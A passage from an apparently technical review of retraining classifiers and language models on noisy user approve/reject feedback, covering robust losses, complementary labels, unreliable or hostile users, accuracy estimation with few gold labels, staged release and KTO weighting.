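| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 50% | 77.38% | 59.15% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 61% | 76.17% | 60.66% |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 45% | 75.07% | 59.73% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 35% | 74.41% | 58.94% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 30% | 71.99% | 58.21% |

The first row supports the explanation. With γ and δ both at 0.7, only 70% of the SST-2 labels are correct, but the model finished 6.5 points above the seed model. Accuracy follows γ + δ much more closely than it follows the share of correct labels. On SST-2, every combination with a higher sum did better than every combination with a lower one, and the same is true on 20 Newsgroups with one small exception.

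The grid cannot show whether both values must be above one half or only their sum must be above 1, because no row has one value below one half and a sum above 1. Users who caught more mistakes (δ = 0.7, γ = 0.5) helped more than users who recognised more correct predictions (γ = 0.7, δ = 0.5), by 1.1 points on SST-2 and 2.4 on 20 Newsgroups. These differences could be due to chance, since the three SST-2 results with a sum of 1 differ by 1.9 points even though the feedback carries no information in any of them.

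Accuracy at the bottom of the table fell far less than this explanation implies. With γ and δ both at 0.3, the wrong class has a 70% majority for every kind of phrase, so a model that learned the majority label would get most phrases wrong. The model still scored 71.99%. Early stopping is the most likely reason, since every run started from the seed model and a large validation set with true labels would show the damage early. Sharma and colleagues do not state which score they monitored. If it was accuracy on true labels, a product without such a validation set could lose much more accuracy.

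### Users who always approve, always reject or lie

In another experiment, each of the 15 users had their own γ and δ, drawn at random around average values for a common user type. For users who reject almost everything, for example, γ averaged 0.09 and δ averaged 0.91.

| Type of user | 20 Newsgroups | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | 73.67% | 88.35% |
| 15 workers from the pilot | 65.37% | 85.61% |
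| Approve almost everything | 60.99% | 77.16% |
| Reject almost everything | 58.92% | 74.13% |
| Almost always give the wrong answer | 55.86% | 64.85% |

Users who approve almost everything turn nearly all the seed model's predictions into labels, so their results are, as expected, within 0.2 points of self-training. Users who reject almost everything did slightly more harm. Sharma and colleagues point out that the seed model is right more than half the time, so blanket approval is wrong less often than blanket rejection. On SST-2, a model that fully learned from blanket rejection would predict the opposite of the seed model and be right on about 23% of phrases. The actual score was 74.13%, which again suggests that training stopped early.

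The 15 pilot workers differed widely, but their feedback worked as well as feedback from 15 identical users with average reliability (65.13% and 85.39% with the same loss). This may be partly because every simulated device had an even mix of classes, which Sharma and colleagues describe as an idealised case. Each class therefore received reactions from all 15 users, and careful users could outvote careless ones. In a real product, one household may make most of the requests for children's songs. If that household approves everything, few other reactions would correct the mistakes in that class.

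### The robust loss

The loss in the last two experiments adds two parts, in a ratio that Sharma and colleagues chose on the validation set:

robust loss = normalised cross-entropy + 2 × reverse cross-entropy

Normalised cross-entropy divides the ordinary loss for the given label by the sum of the losses for all classes. Reverse cross-entropy swaps the label and the prediction in the formula, so it takes the logarithm of the label's probabilities, which are 1 for the given class and 0 for the others. The logarithm of 0 is negative infinity, so programs replace it with a fixed number such as −4. With −4, the loss is 4 × (1 − p), where p is the model's probability for the given class.

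For the newsgroup post with probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, the losses are:

| Given label | Cross-entropy | Normalised | Reverse | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autos | 0.69 | 0.10 | 2.0 | 4.10 |
| Motorcycles | 1.20 | 0.18 | 2.8 | 5.78 |
| Baseball | 1.90 | 0.28 | 3.4 | 7.08 |
| Hockey | 3.00 | 0.44 | 3.8 | 8.04 |

The last column adds up to 25 whatever the model predicts. A loss with a fixed total like this is called symmetric, and the fixed total is what makes it resist wrong labels. Suppose a share η of the labels is wrong, and the wrong ones are spread evenly over the other K − 1 classes. The average loss is then

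(1 − ηK / (K − 1)) × (loss for the true class) + a constant

Wrong labels reduce the weight of the true class's loss, but they don't change which predictions minimise the loss as long as the share of wrong labels, η, is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. With twenty classes, that limit is 95%.

The robust loss gives less weight to labels that the model rates as unlikely. With reverse cross-entropy, the size of the gradient on the given class's score is proportional to 4p(1 − p), where p is the model's probability for that class. This value is 0.19 when p is 5% and 1.00 when p is 50%. With ordinary cross-entropy, the gradient is largest for unlikely labels, at 0.95 when p is 5% and 0.50 when p is 50%.

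| Feedback | Ordinary loss | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2, pilot averages | 85.17% | 85.39% |
| 20 Newsgroups, pilot averages | 65.01% | 65.13% |
| 20 Newsgroups, nearly error-free | 74.30% | 73.29% |
| 20 Newsgroups, hostile | 25.19% | 42.26% |

The robust loss made almost no difference with the pilot's error rates. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the noise was too low for it to help. The kind of error probably matters too. A false confirmation names the class the seed model already ranked most likely, so the robust loss does not discount it. The loss discounts a false rejection of a confident, correct prediction, but it discounts a true rejection of a confident mistake just as much. The guarantee above doesn't apply either, because false confirmations all name the predicted class instead of spreading evenly across the classes.

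There is also a theoretical reason to expect little benefit from changing the loss. *Label Noise* (2024) analyses label errors that depend on the input, and proves that training as if all labels were correct is close to the best that any method can guarantee.

With hostile feedback, the robust loss raised the score by 17 points, the only large improvement in the table. But the resulting 42.26% was still 17 points below the seed model, so developers would have done better to discard the feedback. Sharma and colleagues recommend the robust loss unless developers know that the feedback has very few errors. It limits the damage from a bad batch of users but may lower the score by about one point when users are reliable, and it does not replace checking the retrained model before release.

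The two experiments with hostile users also had different results, although both used the robust loss on 20 Newsgroups. Accuracy was 42.26% in the first, where all users had the same γ and δ, both close to 0. It was 55.86% in the second, where the values varied between users and averaged about 0.09, so a few reactions were correct. It is unclear whether that small difference explains a gap of almost 14 points. In the matching experiments with reliable users, accuracy differed by at most 0.4 points, so it seems to be much less predictable under hostile feedback.

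Robust losses also learn slowly when there are many classes, because they push only weakly towards labels the model considers implausible. With 2,500 classes, as in Kim and Kim's Alexa study, an untrained model gives each class a probability of 0.04%, and reverse cross-entropy pushes about 600 times more weakly than ordinary cross-entropy. *Learning Sign Language Recognition under Label Noise* (2026) cites evidence that robust losses which worked with up to 100 classes largely failed to learn with 1,000. A seed model reduces this problem because it starts with better than even odds on most classes it has to learn.

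Normalised losses also tend to underfit, so their inventors added the second part, according to *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026). *Introducing Fractional Classification Loss for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* (2025) notes that developers usually tune the balance between the parts by trial and error, because they don't know the noise level in advance. Robust losses can also overfit late in training, as two well-known ones did in *Robust Losses from Univariate Base Functions for Noisy-Label Learning* (2026).

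### What simulated users leave out

All of these results come from simulated reactions, and Sharma and colleagues left a test with live users to future work. Their simulated users err at random, whereas real users probably accept the same plausible mistakes repeatedly. Such errors are more like the keyword labels that hurt BERT's performance than the random ones it was robust to. The 85.17% on SST-2 is therefore probably optimistic for a product whose users have the same average γ and δ.

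The simulated users also react to every prediction, and there are only 15 of them. The experiments don't test the schedule for α either, so the accuracies measure the whole system and the contributions of the rejections and the robust loss, but not the contribution of any other part.

### Robust losses for complementary labels

The robust loss above was designed for ordinary labels. In *Learning from Noisy Complementary Labels with Robust Loss Functions*, Ishiguro, Ishida and Sugiyama (2022) derived conditions under which a loss is unaffected when some complementary labels name the true class. Losses that met these conditions significantly improved accuracy on standard datasets with noisy complementary labels.

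Wang and colleagues later tested five of these losses on their human-made complementary labels. The table compares the direct loss with a robust loss derived from mean absolute error, on CIFAR-10:

| Complementary labels | Direct loss | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, error-free | 63.76% | 59.38% |
| Simulated, with random errors | 37.79% | 41.34% |
| Human | 34.77% | 20.23% |

The robust loss was better only when the errors were random. On the human labels it scored more than 14 points below the direct loss, even though Wang and colleagues gave it the transition matrix measured from the true labels. The other four robust losses also reached only about 20% at best. Wang and colleagues conclude that human errors differ fundamentally from simulated ones, but do not say how. For rejected predictions, a gain in simulation is therefore weak grounds for choosing such a loss.

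### Finding false rejections and reusing them

Another defence is to find the false complementary labels. If "not a cat" is false, the image shows a cat, so developers can turn the label into an ordinary one instead of discarding it. *CAVA* does this in three steps:

1. Compare each training image with a small, correctly labelled validation set, and estimate the probability of each class from the most similar images.
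2. Flag the complementary label as false if the class it excludes is the most likely one.
3. Remove the flagged labels, or use them as ordinary labels with cross-entropy. Train on the rest with a complementary-label loss.

On the human-made labels, with 2,000 validation images and the direct loss, the results were:

| Treatment of flagged labels | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-20 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all labels as they are | 42.36% | 7.71% |
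| Remove flagged labels | 80.00% | 10.27% |
| Reuse flagged labels as ordinary labels | 85.69% | 48.86% |

On CIFAR-10, the method flagged 1,990 labels, and 99.7% of them were false. With twenty classes, removing the false labels hardly helped. Most of the gain came from reusing them as ordinary labels.

These figures are upper bounds, because the program that measured similarity between images had been trained on the true labels of the same training images. In a test where 25% of the simulated labels were false, replacing it with a program that had seen none of the true labels lowered accuracy from 91.57% to 87.91% on CIFAR-10 and from 75.34% to 67.37% on CIFAR-20. Developers could also train directly on the 2,000 validation labels, which gave 71.52% on CIFAR-10 and 43.08% on CIFAR-20, the latter only about six points below the result with human labels in the table.

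Rejected predictions are harder to filter. In the theory behind *CAVA*, the excluded class is a random wrong one, so a checking classifier that makes a mistake rarely happens to pick that same class. A rejection always excludes the deployed model's best guess, and a checker with similar training is likely to make the same mistake. The share of flagged rejections that are really false is

f × r / (f × r + (1 − f) × s)

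where f is the share of all rejections that are false, r is how often the checker recognises the right class after a false rejection, and s is how often it repeats the deployed model's mistake after a true one.

For 20 Newsgroups, f is 0.36. If r is 0.8 and the checker's mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong topics, s is about 0.01 and 98% of the flagged rejections are false. If the checker repeats half of the deployed model's mistakes, only 47% are false, and reusing the flagged rejections would add more wrong labels than right ones. In the extreme case, the deployed model checks its own rejected predictions and flags all of them, so every rejection becomes a confirmation and the method becomes self-training again.

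Filtering rejections therefore needs a checker with independent information, such as a larger model or one trained on different data. *CAVA* also covers only problems with up to about twenty classes, and it does not look for false confirmations.

### Weighting users by reliability

Sharma and colleagues suggest giving reliable users more influence when the server averages the models from different devices, but they did not test this. If ten users have γ = δ = 0.9 and five approve everything, the averages are γ = 0.93 and δ = 0.60. Giving the five no weight raises δ to 0.90. Their grid gives a rough idea of the possible gain. With γ at 0.7, a smaller increase in δ, from 0.5 to 0.7, added 3.0 points on SST-2 and 3.5 on 20 Newsgroups.

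However, the model would lose a third of its inputs, including any kinds of request that only those five users make. A less drastic option is to weight the reactions instead of the whole device. The device could apply its user's own γ and δ in the likelihood described earlier, so that careless reactions get little weight while correctly labelled examples on the same device keep their full weight.

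Both options need an estimate of each user's reliability, and that estimate will usually be rough. Developers should therefore give a weight of zero only to users whose answers are clearly random or hostile. Using a negative weight to reverse the answers of a user who is always wrong would work in principle, but a hostile user who notices can start answering correctly, so zero is safer.

### Limiting coordinated feedback

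A minority of hostile users can make feedback worthless. If a share h of users always give the wrong answer and the rest match the pilot's averages, γ + δ falls to 1.34 × (1 − h) on 20 Newsgroups and 1.46 × (1 − h) on SST-2. Feedback carries no information when γ + δ equals 1, which happens when h is 25% on 20 Newsgroups and 32% on SST-2.

A coordinated group can reach such a share with much less feedback by concentrating on one topic. If each of the twenty topics gets 5% of the feedback, hostile accounts that submit posts on only one topic can supply a quarter of its reactions with less than 2% of all feedback. Overall accuracy would hardly change, because the damage affects only one topic in twenty. The rare but one-sided complaints in Peng and colleagues' chatbot data did damage in a similar way.

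Limiting how many reactions count from each user, with a separate limit for each class, makes this kind of attack harder, though it doesn't stop someone who controls many accounts. The limit is especially useful in federated learning, where a hostile device could otherwise gain weight in the average by generating requests. Developers can also compare each class's confirmation rate with its past values and hold back the feedback for any class where the rate changes suddenly. They would have to collect these rates from the devices, and a real change in users' requests could also cause a sudden shift. Sharma and colleagues tested only cases where all users were hostile or none were, so their results do not show how well such limits work against a small, organised group.

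## Checking the retrained classifier with few true labels

Retraining on feedback can make a classifier worse, as it did in some of Sharma and colleagues' simulations, so developers need to test each new version before it replaces the old one. The easiest measure to collect is the share of predictions that users confirm, but this differs from accuracy, and a better measure requires some true labels.

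### From the confirmation rate to accuracy

With the pilot's average γ and δ, users would confirm almost the same share of the seed model's predictions on 20 Newsgroups (65.1%) and SST-2 (65.6%), even though the models' accuracies are 59% and 77% respectively.

Users confirm correct predictions with probability γ and wrong ones with probability 1 − δ, so

share confirmed = accuracy × γ + (1 − accuracy) × (1 − δ)

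Solving for accuracy gives

accuracy = (share confirmed − (1 − δ)) / (γ + δ − 1)

For 20 Newsgroups, the formula gives (0.651 − 0.45) / 0.34 = 0.591, which matches the seed model's true accuracy. The formula dates from 1978, when Rogan and Gladen used it to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that grade other models' answers as correct or incorrect.

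The small denominator magnifies errors in the confirmation rate. With 1,000 reactions, that rate has a standard error of 1.5 percentage points, and dividing by 0.34 gives a standard error of 4.4 points for the estimated accuracy. Errors in γ and δ also affect the estimate. If the true δ were 0.50 instead of 0.55, the same confirmation rate would imply an accuracy of 52%, while a δ of 0.60 would imply 64%.

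The next table applies Lee and colleagues' variance formula to a model that is right 60% of the time. It assumes unlimited user reactions, so all the uncertainty comes from estimating γ and δ on 200 gold-labelled predictions.

| γ and δ (equal) | γ + δ − 1 | Standard error of the accuracy estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 1.7 points |
| 0.90 | 0.8 | 2.7 points |
| 0.80 | 0.6 | 4.7 points |
| 0.70 | 0.4 | 8.1 points |
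| 0.60 | 0.2 | 17 points |
| 0.55 | 0.1 | 35 points |

Developers could instead estimate the model's accuracy by checking its predictions directly against the 200 gold labels, with a standard error of 3.5 points. By Lee and colleagues' formula, if γ and δ are equal, the correction can be more precise than this direct check only when both are above about 0.85. A higher value of one can make up for a somewhat lower value of the other, but the pilot's users fall well short. For 20 Newsgroups, the correction would have a standard error of about 9 points.

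A third option uses both sources. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, study prediction-powered inference, which starts from the direct count and adjusts it:

accuracy = share correct in the gold sample + λ × (share confirmed overall − share confirmed in the gold sample)

If users confirmed a larger share of the gold sample than of all predictions, the sample was probably too easy, so the adjustment lowers the accuracy estimate. The best λ depends on how reliable the users are, and is about 0.36 for 20 Newsgroups. Feedback this noisy is much more useful for training than for measuring accuracy. Even with unlimited feedback, the adjustment would reduce the variance on that dataset by only 12%, as much as having 228 gold labels instead of 200 would.

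### Why the old γ and δ may not fit the new model

Lee and colleagues show that the correction stays unbiased when accuracy changes, as long as γ and δ stay the same. But retraining mainly removes the mistakes that users notice, so the remaining ones are probably harder to spot, which lowers δ. Measuring γ and δ once and reusing them for every later model would therefore probably bias the correction.

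*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example in which correcting for a grader's errors made a comparison between two models worse. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered biology questions, and a third language model graded them. Gemma was actually 4.8 points more accurate, but the grader was much worse at judging its answers, with a γ + δ − 1 of 0.09 compared with 0.38 for Qwen's. The raw grades put Gemma 13 points behind. A correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Prediction-powered inference with separate gold labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at about 15 points.

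On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the grader's reliability did not differ clearly between them. The shared correction still put Gemma behind by 9 points. Fiedler therefore treats similar grader error rates as a minimum requirement for reusing them, but not as a guarantee that the comparison is sound.

### Estimating accuracy from complementary labels

Sometimes nobody can supply true labels. For example, a cardiologist may be sure that a patient's illness is not cardiovascular without knowing what it is. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) show how to estimate a model's accuracy from such answers alone. For each question, they pick a class at random and ask a specialist in that class whether it is the right one. A "no" gives a complementary label, which identifies a class that is wrong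 for that question.

A correct prediction never matches a complementary label, if the specialists are reliable. A wrong prediction matches it with probability 1/(K − 1), because every wrong class is equally likely to be the excluded one. If q is the share of predictions that differ from the complementary label, then

accuracy = (K − 1) × q − (K − 2)

With four classes and q = 0.867, the accuracy is 3 × 0.867 − 2, or 60%.

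Multiplying q by K − 1 also multiplies its sampling error. To be as precise as one ordinary label, the estimate needs

1 + (K − 2) / accuracy

complementary labels. For a model that is right 60% of the time, this is 4.3 with four classes and 31 with twenty. Replacing 200 gold labels on 20 Newsgroups would therefore take 6,200 complementary ones. Mistakes grow in the same way. If just 1% of the complementary labels named the true class, the estimate for a twenty-class model with 60% accuracy would fall to 49%.

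Developers with both kinds of label can average the two estimates, giving each a weight in inverse proportion to its variance. If there are n₁ ordinary and n₂ complementary labels, the weight on the ordinary estimate is

(accuracy + K − 2) × n₁ / (accuracy × n₂ + (accuracy + K − 2) × n₁)

The accuracy in this formula can be a rough first estimate. With four classes, 60% accuracy, 300 ordinary labels and 900 complementary ones, the weight is 0.59, and the standard error falls from 2.8 points with ordinary labels alone to 2.2 points with both.

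Yin and colleagues tested this on small language models answering multiple-choice questions. They generated the complementary labels from the known answers, so the labels contained no mistakes. The combination used K − 1 complementary labels for each ordinary one. The figures after ± are estimated standard errors.

| Test | Options | Accuracy on all questions | 300 ordinary labels | 300 complementary labels | Weighted combination |
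|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (academic subjects) | 10 | 78.0% | 78.3% ± 2.4 | 77.0% ± 8.0 | 78.0% ± 1.8 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 4 | 92.7% | 92.9% ± 1.5 | 92.7% ± 2.7 | 91.9% ± 1.1 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 5 | 44.2% | 47.6% ± 2.9 | 48.4% ± 7.7 | 44.9% ± 2.4 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science; 120 labels) | 4 | 59.5% | 64.2% ± 4.4 | 59.2% ± 9.4 | 65.1% ± 3.3 |

The combination had the smallest standard error on every test, although it was not always closest to the true figure. Complementary labels alone did worst when there were many classes and the model was weak. For a model that assigned financial reports to 16 industries and was right only about a fifth of the time, complementary labels gave a standard error of 16 points, compared with 7 for ordinary labels, even though there were 15 times as many complementary labels.

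Yin and colleagues also used the score to build agents, systems that answer a question through several calls to a language model. Two existing programs, ADAS and AFlow, try out many designs and keep those that score best on a validation set. With complementary labels in place of true ones, both found designs that beat standard hand-made ones on three tests. The comparison slightly favours the programs, because the researchers ran each with both q and the corrected accuracy as the score and reported the better result. The two scores sometimes led to very different results. ADAS did better with q on GPQA (47.2% against 42.4%) but better with the corrected accuracy on medical abstracts (67.8% against 61.6%). Yin and colleagues attribute the differences to the larger variance of the corrected score. However, both scores rank designs tested on the same questions in the same order, so the differences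 must come from chance or from how the programs are affected by the size of the numbers.

### Why the estimator fails on rejected predictions

The estimator is valid only if the excluded class is chosen at random. Yin and colleagues warn that asking people for the most plausible wrong option would make it invalid, and a rejected prediction is the wrong option that the deployed model found most plausible. When the deployed model is scored on its own rejected predictions, every prediction matches the complementary label, so q is 0 and the formula gives an accuracy of −1,800% with twenty classes. A new model that predicted a different class for every one of these examples would score 100%, even if all its new predictions were wrong.

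If a reliable annotator says whether the new model's prediction is right, the answer gives as much information about the model's accuracy as an ordinary label does. This is cheaper than asking annotators about random classes, but developers can reuse the answers about random classes to test any later model.

### What old feedback says about a new model

Users' reactions to the old model's predictions can also help evaluate the new model. If both models predict the same class for an input, the user's reaction applies to both. If the new model predicts a different class, it is probably wrong when the user confirmed the old prediction. When the user rejected the old prediction, the old class was probably wrong, but the new one may be wrong too.

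Suppose reliable users confirmed 591 of the old model's predictions on 1,000 held-out requests and rejected 409. The new model keeps 560 of the confirmed predictions and changes 240 of the rejected ones. Its accuracy is then between 56% and 80%, depending on how many of the 240 new answers are right. With only two classes, all 240 would be right, so the feedback alone would be enough to calculate the accuracy, which would be 80%.

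The requests must be held out from training, because training pushes the new model to agree with the feedback it has seen.

When users are unreliable, developers should use their gold labels on the requests where the two models disagree, which in this example are 271 of 1,000. The other 729 cannot affect the difference in accuracy. If the new model is right on 100 of the 271 and the old one on 31, the new model is 6.9 points more accurate, with a standard error of 1.1 points. Labeling 271 randomly chosen requests instead would give a standard error of about 2.2 points.

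### Choosing α on a small gold set

Sharma and colleagues tuned their schedule for α on a validation set twenty times the size of the seed model's training set. A product team with that many gold labels could use most of them to train a better seed model. Their results therefore rely on much better tuning than a typical team could manage.

A small gold set can detect only large differences in accuracy. If two candidate models make different predictions on 10% of inputs, the difference in their accuracy has a standard error of up to 2.2 points with 200 gold labels and 1.0 with 1,000. Moving α from 0.4 to 0.5 may well change accuracy by less than that. With a few hundred labels, developers can reasonably compare three widely spaced values, such as 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and leave schedules alone. The winner's score will be too high on average, because developers picked it partly for its luck on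 that sample. For the final test, they should use gold labels that they didn't use to pick the winner.

Ishida and colleagues tried tuning without any true labels in 2019. They held out a tenth of their complementary labels and used the unbiased loss to choose the learning rate and stopping point. For models trained with forward correction, this gave 65.4% accuracy on handwritten Japanese characters, compared with 62.0% when they chose by the forward-corrected loss. On photographs of clothing, it did worse, with 73.5% compared with 77.5%. The method also requires the classes in the complementary labels to be chosen at random, so it isn't suitable for rejected predictions.

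### Testing each class

Overall accuracy can hide a large drop in accuracy on one class. If one of twenty equally common topics fell from 60% accuracy to zero, overall accuracy would drop by only 3 points, which improvements on other topics could offset. Accuracy can be measured separately for each topic, but 200 gold labels spread evenly over twenty topics leave only ten for each, so each estimate would have a standard error of about 15 points.

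Developers can identify classes the new model may have gotten worse at, without using labels, by comparing how often the old and new models predict each class on the same requests. If "motorcycles" has almost disappeared from the new model's predictions, that topic should get the next batch of gold labels. Annotators should look for motorcycle posts among all requests, because checking only the posts the model labels "motorcycles" would leave out the ones it misses. When developers label extra examples of a rare or suspicious class, they need to weight each class by its real frequency before calculating overall accuracy.

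### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that predictions made with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Products often rely on calibration, for example when an assistant asks for confirmation only if its confidence is low. Training on noisy feedback with ordinary losses can make a model less calibrated, because it learns how often users confirm its predictions instead of how often they are right.

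To check calibration, developers can sort the gold-labelled predictions by confidence, divide them into bands and compare each band's average confidence with its accuracy. With 200 labels and five bands, each band's accuracy has a standard error of 5 to 8 percentage points, so only large mismatches will show.

If the model is overconfident throughout, dividing all its scores by a constant before applying softmax can correct this. In the earlier example with cat, chicken and dog, dividing the scores by 2 lowers the probability of "chicken" from 0.69 to 0.52 without changing the prediction. Developers choose the constant using gold labels. A single constant cannot correct a model that is overconfident about some classes and underconfident about others.

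### Staged release and rollback

A gold set may miss problems that appear only in use, so the new model should reach users gradually. It can first run alongside the old one with its predictions recorded but not used, which produces the list of disagreements. Next, a small, randomly chosen group of users gets the new model while the others keep the old one. Comparing the groups over the same period avoids mistaking a change in users' requests for an effect of the new model.

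Noisy feedback makes this comparison slow. With the pilot's averages for 20 Newsgroups, a 3-point fall in accuracy lowers the confirmation rate by 1 point. Each group would need about 17,500 reactions for the difference in confirmation rates to be twice its standard error, compared with about 2,100 if users were reliable. If users rated 0.6% of predictions, as in Google's coding assistant, collecting 17,500 reactions would take about 2.9 million requests per group. A trial can therefore catch a serious failure quickly but may miss a small decline. It may also miss a decline in which the new mistakes are harder to notice.

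Developers should keep the old model ready to run so that they can roll back to it. They should decide in advance what will trigger a rollback, such as a fall in the confirmation rate for any common class or a rise in repeated requests. They should also store each user reaction with the version number of the model that made the prediction, so that they can remove feedback on a faulty version from the training data.

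### Mistakes that survive repeated retraining

Most products retrain many times, which gives the mistakes that users overlook a growing share of the total. Suppose half of the seed model's mistakes on 20 Newsgroups are obvious, and users reject 80% of them. The other half are subtle, and users reject only 30%. Together, this gives the pilot's δ of 0.55. If each retraining removes half of the obvious mistakes and none of the subtle ones, the results are:

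| Retrainings | True accuracy | δ | Share confirmed | Accuracy estimated with the original γ and δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59% | 0.55 | 65% | 59% |
| 1 | 69% | 0.47 | 71% | 77% |
| 2 | 74% | 0.40 | 74% | 86% |
| 3 | 77% | 0.36 | 76% | 90% |

After three rounds, the estimate is 13 points too high, and almost nine in ten of the remaining mistakes are subtle. The raw confirmation rate stays near the true accuracy only because false confirmations and false rejections happen to cancel out. Users have confirmed most of the subtle mistakes in every round, so wrong labels for the same kinds of input accumulate in the training data.

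*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) studies a more extreme case, in which the previous model labels some of each round's new examples and no human checks them. In one of the paper's examples, some photographs could show either a doctor or a nurse, and the dataset has twice as many nurses as doctors. A classifier that always picks the more likely class will label all of these photographs "nurse", which makes the next training set more skewed. In one of their experiments, retraining made an image classifier more accurate overall but also more biased. In another, retraining significantly amplified gender bias in a model that identifies people's roles in photographs.

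They also prove that if each round adds m examples with human labels and k with the model's labels, the total bias is at most (m + k)/m times the bias that a single round of training can add. This factor is 2 when people supply half of the new labels and 10 when they supply a tenth. The result requires that the inputs do not change over time. *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (Veprikov, 2024) drops that restriction and includes cases where a model's predictions change the data it later learns from. For example, users of a voice assistant might stop making requests that usually fail.

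User feedback falls between human labels and the model's own labels, because when users approve everything or their silence is counted as agreement, the resulting label only repeats the model's prediction. Lockhart and colleagues warn that retraining on silence counted as agreement could make a classifier worse. The most direct protection is to have annotators label a small random sample of requests in every round, including those users confirmed or ignored, and to add some of those labels to the training data.

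### Acceptance checklist

1. Test the new model on a random sample of recent requests with gold labels that played no part in training or tuning.
2. Compare it with both the deployed model and the original seed model, and spend any extra gold labels on the requests where they disagree.
3. Accept it only if its gain over the deployed model is at least twice the standard error.
4. Check that no class has lost more accuracy than a limit set in advance, and that none has vanished from the predictions.
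5. Compare confidence with accuracy in each band, and correct the scores if they differ clearly.
6. Measure γ and δ again on the new model's predictions before using them to correct its confirmation rate.
7. Release it to a small random group first, with the old model ready and the rollback triggers written down.
8. Record the model version with every reaction, and collect fresh gold labels before the next retraining.

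## Weighting approval and rejection in language models

A language model, the kind of model behind a chatbot, is also a classifier. It writes a response one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives a probability to every token in a fixed vocabulary. Users can approve or reject the finished response with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Several studies have compared different weights on approved and rejected responses, which research on user feedback for other classifiers has not done. Most of these studies used labels from annotators or checking programs instead of users.

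### One reaction to many tokens

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, analysed what happens when training penalises a token from a wrong answer. The scores of the other tokens rise in proportion to their current probabilities, as the scores of the other classes do under the direct loss. But the penalty here is on the token's probability p, so the gradient that lowers the token's score is p(1 − p) instead of p. For a token with a probability of 99%, that is about 0.01 instead of 0.99. The small gradient suits text, because even a wrong answer consists mostly of ordinary language that the model should keep, but in a classifier it would leave confident mistakes almost uncorrected.

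A thumbs-down doesn't show which tokens were wrong, and much of a rejected response may be good. *Unearthing Gems from Stones* (2025) reports on a model trained on 19,000 worked solutions, all with wrong final answers. On the mathematics competition AIME 2024, it scored about 32 points above the 10% scored by a standard version of the same model. Training on the same number of correct solutions raised scores by only another 5 to 10 points across the tests. The wrong solutions came from a dataset associated with the reasoning model R1, and the checking and retrying in them probably explains much of the gain.

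*GAW-PO* (2026) tests which tokens to penalise in DPO, a method that trains on pairs of responses, one preferred to the other. Cutting the penalty on every rejected token to 0.489 of its usual strength made training much more stable. Varying the penalty by token, with the same average, added another 2.09 points overall and 12.95 on a programming test, where a rejected program can share much of its structure with the preferred one. A classifier's prediction is not made up of tokens, so only the overall strength of the penalty has an equivalent in a classifier.

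Another difference is that a question can have many good answers. Training on one approved response lowers the probability of all the others, including equally good ones. In a classifier with one right class per input, every other class should lose probability.

### Separate weights in KTO

Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, introduced a method that needs only a label of "desirable" or "undesirable" for each response, like a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists who found that people are more sensitive to losses than to gains. The losses are

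- for a desirable response, D × (1 − s(r − z))
- for an undesirable response, U × (1 − s(z − r))

D and U are the two weights. r is the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the new model to its probability under the original, and z estimates how far the new model has drifted from the original overall. The function s is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1 with adjustable steepness.

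The push on a response is strongest when r equals z and weakens as r moves away from z in either direction. When the difference between them, multiplied by the steepness, reaches 4, the push is 7% of its maximum. KTO therefore learns little from a "desirable" response that the new model has made very unlikely. This helps if the label is wrong, but Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that the method may also learn little from correct examples that are hard to learn. The robust loss in Sharma and colleagues' experiments has the same drawback.

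For the weights, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend keeping

(D × number of desirable responses) / (U × number of undesirable responses)

between 1 and 1.5. With ten undesirable responses for every desirable one, D should be 10 to 15 times U. They tested such an imbalance by discarding 90% of the desirable responses and setting D to 13.33. The resulting model still outperformed one trained with DPO on the full set of pairs.

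They also varied D with U fixed at 1, using equal numbers of both kinds of response. The table shows scores on tests of general knowledge (MMLU), school mathematics (GSM8K), programming (HumanEval) and difficult reasoning (BBH):

| D | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | BBH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 57.4 | 47.0 | 32.2 | 30.5 |
| 0.75 | 58.3 | 52.0 | 30.3 | 50.6 |
| 1.00 | 58.6 | 53.5 | 30.9 | 52.6 |
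| 1.33 | 58.5 | 52.0 | 32.8 | 45.4 |
| 2.00 | 58.1 | 43.0 | 32.1 | 45.3 |

Equal weights did best on three of the four tests. A weight of 1.33 is within the recommended range but lowered the BBH score by 7 points, so the range is only a starting point for tuning. Ethayarajh and colleagues also suggest giving undesirable responses more total weight when avoiding bad output matters most, such as when preventing toxic language.

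The rule would distort a classifier's probabilities. A ratio of 1 has the same effect as averaging the two losses separately, which in the earlier example lowered the learned probability of a class from 60% to 45%. A ratio of 1.5 would still lower it to 55%.

### Learning from right and wrong answers separately

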